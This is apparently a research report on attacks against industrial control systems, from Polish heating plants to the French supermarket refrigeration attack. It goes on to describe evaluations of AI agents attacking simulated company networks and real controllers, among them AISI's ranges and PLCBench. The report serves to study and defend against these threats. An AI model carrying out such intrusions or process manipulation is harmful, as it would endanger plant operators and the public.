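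The attackers put much more effort into the large heating plant. CERT Polska found signs of intruders there from as early as March 2025, though it could not confirm that they were the same people. The intruders showed particular interest in industrial systems, but on the day of the attack, the attackers tried only to erase data on computers, and the plant's security software blocked them.

The public record contained only this failure until August 2026, when CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on another heating plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers had entered through a private mobile data network that connects remote equipment. Its settings let any device communicate with any other, which CERT Polska says is common in Poland and widespread abroad. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that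 treats the plant's process water, so the plant could no longer generate electricity and heat together.

The attack began at about 7 a.m., according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant Controls via Private Cellular Network* (2026) reports that recovery was under way by about 7:30, while the intruders were still active. No customers lost heat or electricity. The operators first blamed a contractor because the shutdown happened during maintenance, according to The Record, a security news service. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Some attacks on industrial equipment are probably never counted because staff fix the fault without investigating the cause.

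CERT Polska says a single actor carried out the December attacks it first disclosed, and the evidence matches a Russia-linked group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, according to Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026). ESET and Dragos instead linked the campaign to Sandworm. Both groups have ties to Russian intelligence services, so the disagreement is mainly about which service was responsible.

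### French supermarkets

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at French supermarkets and food distribution sites. Defrosting, which warms a refrigerator to melt the ice inside, normally runs for about two hours a day. Clubic reports that the attackers made it run without a time limit, at temperatures of up to 50°C, and turned off the alarms. Large amounts of food spoiled, and about twenty fires broke out.

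Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* reports that the economy minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament the attack had affected around 700 sites. The retailers' figures add up to about 500 shops, excluding E. Leclerc: at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, more than 100 Coopérative U, 80 Carrefour and about 25 Monoprix. Not every targeted shop necessarily suffered the full effect. Noticiascol's *Ciberataque masivo paraliza supermercados en Europa* (2026) reports that, according to Intermarché's parent company, 150 of its stores heated up for about six hours and had to throw away everything in their refrigerators.

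Intermarché's chief executive put the damage at tens of millions of euros. Cybernews' *Hackers turn up supermarket fridges to 50°C, threatening millions in food losses* reports that two supermarkets in Alsace lost stock worth €270,000 between them, an average of €135,000 each. At that rate, 150 stores would have lost about €20 million and 500 stores about €68 million, which makes the chief executive's estimate plausible. This is only a rough check, because larger stores have more to lose.

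The controllers came from several brands. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, listed products from Danfoss, Copeland and Dixell in a statement reproduced in Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026). Danfoss said most of its affected equipment was too old to receive updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

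Security researchers had warned about such equipment. HotHardware's *Sour Grapes* describes ten flaws that the security company Armis found in Copeland controllers, and another company, Claroty, published flaws in a Danfoss controller in August 2026. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (2026) notes that researchers had located several thousand management interfaces on the open internet. It adds that no public evidence showed the attackers had used the published flaws. The attackers may not have needed those flaws. Vincent Strubel, who heads ANSSI, blamed failures of basic security, and Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security company Synacktiv, said that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this".

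On 9 November, the French foreign minister accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of the attack and summoned the Iranian ambassador (Khaleej Times, *France accuses IRGC of cyberattack on supermarket fridges, summons Iran ambassador*, 2026). The Paris prosecutor requested international arrest warrants for the leader of the Shahid Kaveh unit and his two deputies. American agencies say this unit also operates as CyberAv3ngers, the group behind the Unitronics attacks. Investigators cite methods typical of the unit, traces of Farsi, and internet addresses that led to devices in Iran. Clubic cautions that attackers can disguise an address, that Iran usually denies such operations, and that an investigation is not a conviction.

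### One ruined refrigeration system and one broken worm

An intruder at an Israeli food producer did far more damage to refrigeration equipment than the attackers did at a typical French supermarket. Help Net Security describes the case, which the security company Kaspersky included in its review of about forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026. The intruder destroyed compressors designed for gas by changing valve positions so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded them, and locked the staff out of the central controller. Engineers took most of a week to rebuild the system because the replacement compressors differed from the old ones, so all the equipment around them had to be reworked.

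Profero, which handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a group it says the Iranian state directs. Sending a command to a controller is easy, as Help Net Security points out, but the intruder also knew what would ruin a compressor. A lucky guess is possible, but a random change to a valve seems much more likely to trip an alarm or spoil some food than to wreck the machinery.

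The developers of ZionSiphon, malware meant for Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, apparently lacked this kind of knowledge. Darktrace, a security company, found that the malware could copy itself through USB drives, but that an error in its check for the right target made it delete itself. Correcting the error would not have been enough to make the attack work, because the function that was supposed to raise chlorine levels and water pressure only added text to a file, and the code for communicating with industrial devices was incomplete. Darktrace thinks a working version could have done real damage.

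Weaver and colleagues had noticed the same imbalance in the worms of their time. ZionSiphon's developers would also have needed a desalination plant, or at least a good model of one, to test the payload. Kaspersky's researchers describe many recent attempted attacks on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

Two cases can't show how often the outcome depends on knowledge rather than on carelessness or lack of time. ZionSiphon's faulty target check was an ordinary programming mistake that a competent programmer could have fixed without knowing anything about water systems. But the food plant case shows how much one person or a small group can do with the right knowledge and no special tools.

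### Sites reached and physical effect

The table covers attacks and tools since 2022. The number of sites reached is often uncertain, and in several cases only some of the sites suffered a physical effect.

| Case | Sites reached | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| PIPEDREAM, 2022 | None known | None known |
| Industroyer2, 2022 | One energy company | Defenders stopped the attack |
| Unitronics controllers, 2023 | At least 75 controllers in the US, others abroad | Usually none; about 180 Irish homes without water for two days |
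| FrostyGoop, 2024 | One heating company | More than 600 buildings without heating for almost two days |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least 30 | Damaged control devices; electricity production continued |
| Polish heating plants, 2025 | Two | Turbine and water treatment briefly stopped at one plant |
| Iran-linked activity in the US, 2026 | Unclear | Falsified displays, disabled alarms and shutdown logic |
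| Minnesota water systems, July 2026 | More than 30 | One plant offline; several cities lost some automatic control |
| Water utilities in at least seven states, July 2026 | Unclear | Some lost pressure or had flooding |
| Israeli food plant, 2026 | One | Destroyed compressors; most of a week to rebuild |
| ZionSiphon, 2026 | None known | None; payload unfinished |
| French food retailers, October 2026 | About 700 | Spoiled food and about 20 fires |

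None of these attackers is known to have relied on AI. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* says that another attack kept a British gas turbine plant offline for four days, and that nobody has publicly attributed either that attack or the disruption at the American water utilities to AI. The published findings on the French case describe simple methods and don't mention AI. An attacker did use AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but there is no evidence that they reached its control systems.

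### What the supermarkets had in common

The French attack is the clearest case so far of a physical effect at many sites that was more than a nuisance. The stores belonged to competing companies and were spread across the country, but they used controllers from a few common brands, all of which could start a defrost. An attacker who studied one of these controllers therefore learned what to do at hundreds of stores.

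The process was also the same everywhere, which matters at least as much. Warming the refrigerators for six hours would spoil the food in any store. The attackers did not have to find a weakness in each store, because the manufacturers had supplied a function that warms the refrigerators and does harm if it runs for too long. The attackers also turned off the alarms, which gave the food time to spoil because few people would have been in the shops on a Sunday night to notice.

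The cost formula describes this well. Suppose, for illustration, that the attackers spent 100 days finding the right controllers and practising on one they had bought, and then ten minutes on each store. The 700 sites would have added about 15 working days. Process knowledge, payload and testing would all have been part of shared development, as they are for a worm, and the attackers would only have had to log in and start the defrost at each store. With the per-target work of the bespoke attack in the first section, 700 sites would have taken 700,000 days.

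In Poland, the attackers also found similar devices at many sites, but ruining them did not stop the turbines. In Minnesota, the effects differed from city to city, and staff could run much of the equipment by hand. To cause the same harm at many sites, attackers therefore need the sites to have similar equipment as well as shared controllers, and the controllers must be able to perform an action that is harmful at every site. Supermarket refrigeration meets these conditions unusually well, but two chemical plants with identical PLCs may make different products in different vessels.

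The depth at each store was moderate. The owners lost their fresh and frozen stock and had to check the equipment before refilling it, but most probably did not have to replace their refrigeration systems. The fires were the most serious effect. If each of the twenty or so fires broke out at a different site, about 3% of the 700 sites had one, and the attackers probably could not have predicted which. This would have been a very unreliable way to destroy the buildings.

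The damage at the Israeli food plant was deeper, but repeating it at 700 sites would require all of them to have the same arrangement of valves and compressors, with the same weakness. Even at that one plant, the replacement compressors did not match the originals.

The French attack could at least be repeated elsewhere. On the night of 1 to 2 November, three weeks after ANSSI published a warning about the controllers, attackers struck supermarkets in Belgium, Luxembourg and Sweden. This second wave hit more than 100 establishments across Europe, according to Head Topics' *France seeks arrest warrants for Iran Revolutionary Guards over supermarket fridge cyberattack*. It also affected refrigerators at French blood banks, where staff moved some blood to other cold stores. In August, refrigerators had also failed at several American military shops, and Pentagon investigators were treating the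 failures as a suspected cyberattack. Reuters could not establish whether the same people were behind all these incidents.

A warning can reach every owner at once, but someone still has to protect each store individually. Tellier told the news agency Anadolu that technicians have to update some refrigeration systems by connecting a USB stick to every device. The oldest models no longer receive updates. Defenders of such equipment now have to do a lot of work at each site, which is what used to hold back attackers.

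## 2016–2026: Automated exploit development and the falling cost of access

The attackers who heated the French refrigerators apparently needed little skill to get in, because basic security had failed. Breaking into a better-protected company takes more work, which for a long time only skilled people could do. By the end of 2026, AI models could do much of that work by themselves, at least in simulated networks.

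### From a flaw to the system that matters

Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of up to 100 characters but never checks the name's length. An attacker first has to find the flaw, which is the missing check. They can then prove it is usable by sending a longer name. The extra characters overwrite whatever the program stored next to the name, and the program crashes.

A crash only stops the program. To take control, the attacker has to choose the extra characters so that the program does what the attacker wants. Modern systems make this hard, for example by changing the layout of memory each time a program starts. An exploit also has to be reliable, because one that fails nine times in ten causes crashes that somebody may investigate. Code Red II, for example, crashed Windows NT systems instead of infecting them.

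Even a reliable exploit usually gives the attacker one machine, and rarely the one they want. They then have to move through the network, collecting passwords and permissions, until they reach their target. NotPetya did this automatically in 2017, but only with the few methods its developers had built in.

Attackers often skip the earlier steps, such as writing exploits. Those behind the 2015 Ukrainian blackout and the Unitronics campaign apparently relied mostly on stolen, default or missing passwords, so a cheaper way to write exploits would have saved them little.

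### Two contests for machines

In August 2016, seven computer systems competed without human help in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in Las Vegas organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each system received programs it had never seen, looked for flaws, repaired its own copies and attacked its opponents' copies. To score with an attack, a system had to show that it could control a program or read protected memory. It lost points if a repair broke a program or slowed it down.

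The systems relied mainly on two older techniques. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and records which ones crash it. This works poorly when the program requires an exact value. If it continues only when 7x + 3 = 52, and x can be any of about 4.3 billion numbers, random guesses will almost never get through. Symbolic execution treats x as an unknown and solves the equation, which gives x = 7 at once. But it has to consider each path through the program separately, and 20 successive yes-or-no decisions produce more than a million paths. Used together, the two techniques reach more of a program's code than either does alone.

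The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million, although it malfunctioned for part of the contest. It then competed against teams of people in a hacking competition and came last. The contest between machines had also been much simpler than real hacking. DARPA had planted flaws in programs written for it, and the programs ran on an operating system with only seven basic functions, whereas Linux has hundreds.

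DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software. The seven finalists combined language models with techniques such as fuzzing to search 54 million lines of code, in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. They found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software and supplied repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152 and the average time to submit a repair at 45 minutes.

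These systems had to supply inputs that triggered the flaws, but they did not have to turn those flaws into exploits that took control. That step remained difficult for most AI models into 2026. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits. It adds that other leading models could find flaws, but that creating an exploit with those models was not automated. Neither of DARPA's contests required a system to move through a network.

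### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured both exploitation and movement through networks. It began with short exercises in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025, a model completed for the first time a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. By April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

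AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two newer models then exceeded the trend. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks could not measure the limit of its ability.

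A real intrusion requires a long series of such steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. To test this, AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks where testers can stage attacks without touching real systems. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours.

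Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones and never finished it. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten attempts. Its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so much of the improvement came from the three that finished. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six out of ten attempts and also completed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three out of ten attempts.

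Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. If a model had the same independent chance of success at each of the 32 steps, it would need a 96.3% chance per step to finish three in ten attempts, and 98.4% to finish six in ten. In practice, some steps are much harder than others and a model can often try again, but the same effect helps explain how models went from never finishing the range to finishing most attempts within months.

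The Last Ones was an easy target in other ways. The attacker started inside the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI had built The Last Ones around a chain of weaknesses that led to the end, but it planted no such route in its next major test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve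 Zero Energy.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes a network with separate Windows account systems for ordinary business, network management and research. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software, and a dedicated machine for administrators. The AI model started with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research computers.

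AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. All three models in the table are OpenAI's, and the numbers of runs come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

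An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

There was no planted route, so the models had to do something closer to research. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

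GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, although the two models scored similarly on shorter tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the outside security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on individual network attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. The model also attacked the same network in every run, so the results are better evidence of its reliability there than of its chances against a different company.

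### What made the test easier

AISI made an error in the router's settings that helped the models considerably, because it let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says they therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login details. The results show much more about what the models could do inside a network than about whether they could get in. In the next version, AISI plans to test models starting both outside and inside the network.

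AISI had also switched off Windows protections that help keep login secrets from intruders, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models only had to recover the protected form of one administrator's password, not steal the company's research, remain in the network for months or disrupt anything.

The absence of human defenders probably matters more. The automatic security software was running, but no person or AI system investigated suspicious activity or shut the intruder out. Irregular's results suggest that the newer model had improved least at evading detection. On challenges that test this skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

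Finally, AISI disabled the models' safeguards. An attacker using the public version would have to get past its refusals and OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But safeguards offer much less protection with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found these models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

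Zero Energy may have been harder than a real network in some ways. It had no users to deceive and no forgotten old servers, and its small size left fewer places to look for a weakness. Haigh thinks it may have been more secure than many real company networks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI believes that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them.

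Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. But he says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

Outside simulations, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk as Critical, its highest level, if the model can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened (well-protected) real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. After preliminary tests of Astra, then unreleased, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two companies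 may define "hardened" differently.

### Many different intrusions at once

Breaking into each additional machine still costs far less with a worm than with an AI agent. But a worm can enter only machines with the flaws or passwords it was built to use. And once defenders understand its exploit, the same fix protects every target.

An agent can look for a different route into each network, so an attacker who runs 100 copies at once is attempting 100 separate intrusions. The computing would cost about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. If one victim finds and repairs the flaw used against it, the repair may not protect the other 99, because their intruders perhaps used other flaws. This removes one of the main reasons wide attacks depended on identical software, at least for gaining access.

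Running the intrusions at the same time also limits the risk that discovery of one will alert the other victims. More targets still give defenders more chances, as Maschmeyer argues, but if most intrusions take less than a day, the other victims have only hours to receive a warning and act on it. This advantage shrinks if the attackers must then stay hidden while they study a plant.

The $168 covers only computing. Attackers would also pay for a way into each network, an unrestricted model, and people to supervise the work. Some attempts would fail, but even if only one in ten succeeded, the computing cost per success would be $1,680, which is still trivial for a criminal group. The price of computing is therefore unlikely to limit such attacks. Detection or the difficulty of getting in is a more plausible limit.

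The attackers behind the 2015 blackout and Triton needed months to reach the industrial systems they wanted. An agent that did this in a day would save an attacker a lot of time, but Zero Energy doesn't show how much of those months an agent would save, because the attackers were hiding from real staff and learning about the sites as they went.

Cheaper intrusions may also bring in new attackers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that agents can now write and run the small programs that novices could not write themselves. In RAND's tests, one model used the progress a different model had made on a target, which saved time and money. If a company only partly cleans up after one intrusion, the next could therefore be cheaper.

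Real attackers had begun to use AI for such work by the end of 2026. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reports that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Neither report gives the attackers' costs or shows how much the attackers relied on AI to get in.

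### Faster repairs and slow equipment

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and access to their own source code gives them an advantage. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that the British government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026) describes a trial in which government teams used such models for a month to scan code at nine public organisations. AISI and the NCSC also recommend AI for detecting threats, which might supply some of the active defence that Zero Energy lacked.

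But a repair protects a computer only once somebody installs it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was. In May 2025, NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* warned that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days and would shrink further. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised dealing with flaws within hours. Its head, Richard Horne, has spoken of the time for urgent repairs falling to minutes.

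Few industrial plants can do this. Engineers usually have to test an update with the manufacturer's help and wait until they can stop the process. Controllers often stay in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, sometimes after their makers have stopped issuing updates. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with the British intelligence agency GCHQ, adds that many of these systems were not designed with security in mind.

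Faster exploit development raises the risk to an office that patches quickly more than the risk to an industrial plant that patches slowly. Suppose attackers need 30 days to build an exploit from a published patch. An office that installs patches after 14 days is safe from that exploit, but if AI cuts the 30 days to one, the office is exposed for 13 days. For a plant that installs patches only during a yearly shutdown, the same change raises average exposure from about five months to about six. AI probably adds more to the plant's risk by finding flaws in unusual products that few human experts have studied than by speeding up exploits.

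The main defence for equipment that owners cannot update quickly is to make it harder to reach. The NCSC advises taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh acknowledging that none of his advice is new. These measures help against stolen passwords as well as AI-written exploits. An owner can often separate a controller from the office network long before replacing it, but the separation has to withstand an intruder who controls the office computers.

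All this evidence concerns the access term, *a*, in the cost formula. AI has probably reduced it sharply for networks that nobody watches closely, and by an unknown amount for well-defended ones. Neither DARPA's contests nor AISI's tests on company networks measured a physical effect. An agent that took over a water company's office as thoroughly as the Astra models took over Zero Energy might reach the computers that engineers use to program the pumps. It would still have to find out which commands could make the tank overflow.

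## 2026: AI agents tested on industrial controllers

An intruder who has taken over a company's office network may be able to send messages to the controller that runs its pumps. PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026, tests what an AI agent can do with that access. The researchers, from two Chinese universities and the University of Bristol, connected agents to real industrial controllers and told them to push a simulated process into a harmful state. Five AI models succeeded in 75 of 240 runs in total, and the best succeeded in 38 of its 48.

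### How PLCBench works

The researchers used PLCs made by Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, which each use a different communication protocol. The controllers were real, but a computer simulated the plant. It received each controller's commands, calculated how the process would respond, and sent back the readings that sensors would have produced. The four simulated processes were a single tank, a heater, a vessel of heated liquid in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four connected tanks.

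Each controller ran each process, giving 16 combinations. Five models attempted every combination three times: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7.

An agent began with the controller's network address, a description of the process, the harmful state it had to cause, and limited feedback on the process's behavior. It could write and run its own programs and use public software for industrial protocols. The researchers did not tell it which protocol the controller used, which memory location belonged to which pump or heater, or what the control program did. SABOT, the software from 2012, could also match memory locations to devices, but it needed a copy of the control program. An agent in PLCBench had to work out the matches by changing values and watching how the process responded.

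A run lasted at most one hour or 100 actions, and about half an hour on average. The researchers judged each run by applying fixed rules to recordings of the network traffic and the simulated process, and ignored the agent's account of its own progress because it could be wrong. They had checked beforehand that, in every combination, the process stayed normal for an hour without interference and a script with full knowledge of the set-up could reach the harmful state, so no task was impossible. If a model refused to take part, that counted as a failure, so a low score does not always mean a lack of ability.

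### Where the runs stopped

The researchers divided the attack into six stages.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found the controller's service | 191 | 49 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 | 49 |
| Wrote any value to it | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a process variable | 137 | 4 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

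Only five runs read data but then failed to change a process variable. Most failures came earlier or later. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to such changes, so an agent that could read from a controller could nearly always write to it too.

The first barrier was getting the controller to communicate at all. 98 runs failed there, 96 of them on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. Agents read data from the Siemens controller in all 60 runs and from the Schneider controller in 58. They found the Beckhoff controller's service every time but read data from it in only 12 runs. They found the Mitsubishi controller's service in only 12 runs, and read data in all 12. Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 failed at this barrier in all 72 of their runs on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. Most of the failed runs on the Beckhoff controller did not end early, as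 40 of the 48 used all 100 actions.

Each protocol appeared on only one controller, so Zhou and colleagues can't tell whether the protocol or something else about the device caused the trouble. In a further test, they ran all four processes on a software controller with one simple, common protocol. Agents changed a process variable in all 60 runs and held the harmful state in 30.

Zhou and colleagues call this barrier "friction" and warn against relying on it for security. It probably also does little to limit breadth, because someone who works out how to communicate with one make of controller can give the agent code to use at every site with that make. PIPEDREAM's developers provided such code to their operators, and the cost formula counts this work as shared development.

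The second barrier was the process, which stopped 62 of the 137 runs that had changed a process variable. The agent had to find a change that the control program would not undo, then maintain the effect while protective functions worked against it.

| Process | Harmful state | Runs that changed a process variable | Runs that held the harmful state |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Single tank | High level | 34 | 25 |
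| Heater | High temperature | 36 | 20 |
| Heated liquid | High level and high temperature together | 34 | 19 |
| Four connected tanks | One tank high while another stays about half full | 33 | 11 |

The four tanks were the hardest because a change meant for one tank also affected others. In 14 of the 33 runs, the agent did not disturb them for even five seconds. Across 70 runs on the heater and the heated liquid, agents caused a disturbance in 65 but held the harmful state in only 39.

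The protective functions did not fully cover any of the four harmful states. Each function reacted to one extreme reading, but the harmful state began just short of that limit or combined several less extreme readings. For example, when the level of the heated liquid rose too high, the protection changed the flow in and out but did not adjust the heater. The researchers wrote these functions for the test, so the gaps are not evidence of a flaw in the manufacturers' products. But an engineer who protects each tank separately could make the same mistake at a real plant.

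GPT-5.5 usually got past the second barrier, holding the harmful state in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a process variable. The other four models together held it in only 37 of 97 such runs. Eight of GPT-5.5's ten failures came at the first barrier, on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. An attacker who gave it working connections to those controllers might therefore have prevented most of its failures.

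### How reliable the agents were

GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in all 16 combinations of controller and process, and in all three attempts in nine of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash came second with 15 successful runs out of 48, followed by Kimi K2.7 with nine, Sonnet 5 with eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro with five. These four models succeeded in all three attempts at a combination only three times between them.

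GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs for nine of the 16 combinations, close to what its overall success rate of 79% would suggest. A model with a 79% chance of success in every run would succeed three times in a row about half the time, or in roughly eight of 16 combinations. GPT-5.5's results varied more notably by controller. It succeeded in all 12 runs on the Siemens controller, 11 on the Schneider, nine on the Beckhoff and six on the Mitsubishi.

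How much this unreliability matters depends on the attacker's goal. A government that needs a particular plant to fail on a particular day can't rely on an agent that fails one time in five even in a laboratory. An attacker who would settle for any 50 plants out of 100 has much less reason to worry about individual failures, unless a failed attempt alerts the other plants.

### What better feedback changed

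Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents more information about the process, such as intermediate physical quantities, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent changes. They repeated 90 runs this way, with the same models, on the Siemens and Schneider controllers and every process except the single tank. They still withheld the protocol, the control program and the meaning of each memory location.

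Agents read data in all 90 runs with each type of feedback, so the extra information made a difference only after the first barrier. Among the runs in which agents had changed a process variable, they held the harmful state in 38 of 86 (44.2%) with the original feedback and 57 of 89 (64.0%) with the richer feedback.

A likely reason is that the agents could tell sooner why a change wasn't working. If the water level stays the same, an agent can't tell from that alone whether it changed an irrelevant value or the controller is counteracting a change to the right one. The state of the control loop would distinguish these cases. The researchers say only that agents had more success with richer feedback. They added several kinds of information at once, so the experiment can't show which kind helped.

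At a real plant, operators see much of this information on their screens, so an attacker who takes over both the monitoring system and a controller may do better than one who can reach only the controller. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping access to detailed monitoring data separate from permission to change anything, though they did not test this or any other defence.

### What the agents did not have to do

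PLCBench begins when the attacker can already reach a controller, so the agents did not have to break into a company, find the controller on its network or avoid detection along the way. Each run involved one controller and a simplified process, whereas a plant may have many controllers that affect one another.

The researchers also told the agents which state of the process would be harmful, so the agents only had to find out how to cause it. PLCBench therefore did not test whether an AI could work out for itself what would harm an unfamiliar plant, as Stuxnet's makers had to.

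Within the one-hour limit, however, GPT-5.5 usually matched enough memory locations to physical parts to control the simulated processes, a task that Green and colleagues had found especially time-consuming. AI therefore already seems able to sharply reduce part of the process knowledge term, *k*, but PLCBench did not measure another part of it.

The agents also faced no operators who could watch the readings or close a valve by hand, and nobody investigated the strange traffic. GPT-5.5 typically needed 38 actions to reach the harmful state and hold it for long enough, and some of these were trial changes that could have set off alarms at a working plant. All the protection was in the controllers that the agents were changing, with no independent safety system like the float switch on the water tank.

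Some of the rules made the task harder than a real attack. The agents were not allowed to reprogram or shut down a controller, although the makers of Triton had reprogrammed the controllers they attacked. The researchers also limited how fast the agents could send requests. GPT-5.5 was already a few months old when the study appeared, and its successors may be better at the steps where it failed.

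### Cooling Tower

AISI's second cyber range, Cooling Tower, covers some of the work that comes before PLCBench's starting point. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model starts inside the network, as in The Last Ones, but must get through ordinary IT systems before reaching the industrial equipment.

The first models to try the range did not get past those ordinary systems. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April 2026, but it got stuck on the IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps rather than on the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

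In PLCBench, where researchers connected GPT-5.5 directly to a controller, it usually caused the harmful state, but it did not reach the controller when it had to get there through a company's computers. The two tests differ in many ways, but they suggest that ordinary IT systems may sometimes protect a plant better than the obscurity of its controllers does. That protection may already be weaker, since GPT-6 Astra later solved the much harder company network in Zero Energy in every completed run.

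In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI doesn't explain in its announcement how the model got past the IT steps in the successful attempts or what it did to the controllers. Like PLCBench, the range had no active defenders.

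### Tests by security companies

Three security companies published related tests in 2026. All three have a commercial reason to make customers worry about AI. Two did not name the models they tested, which makes their results hard to check.

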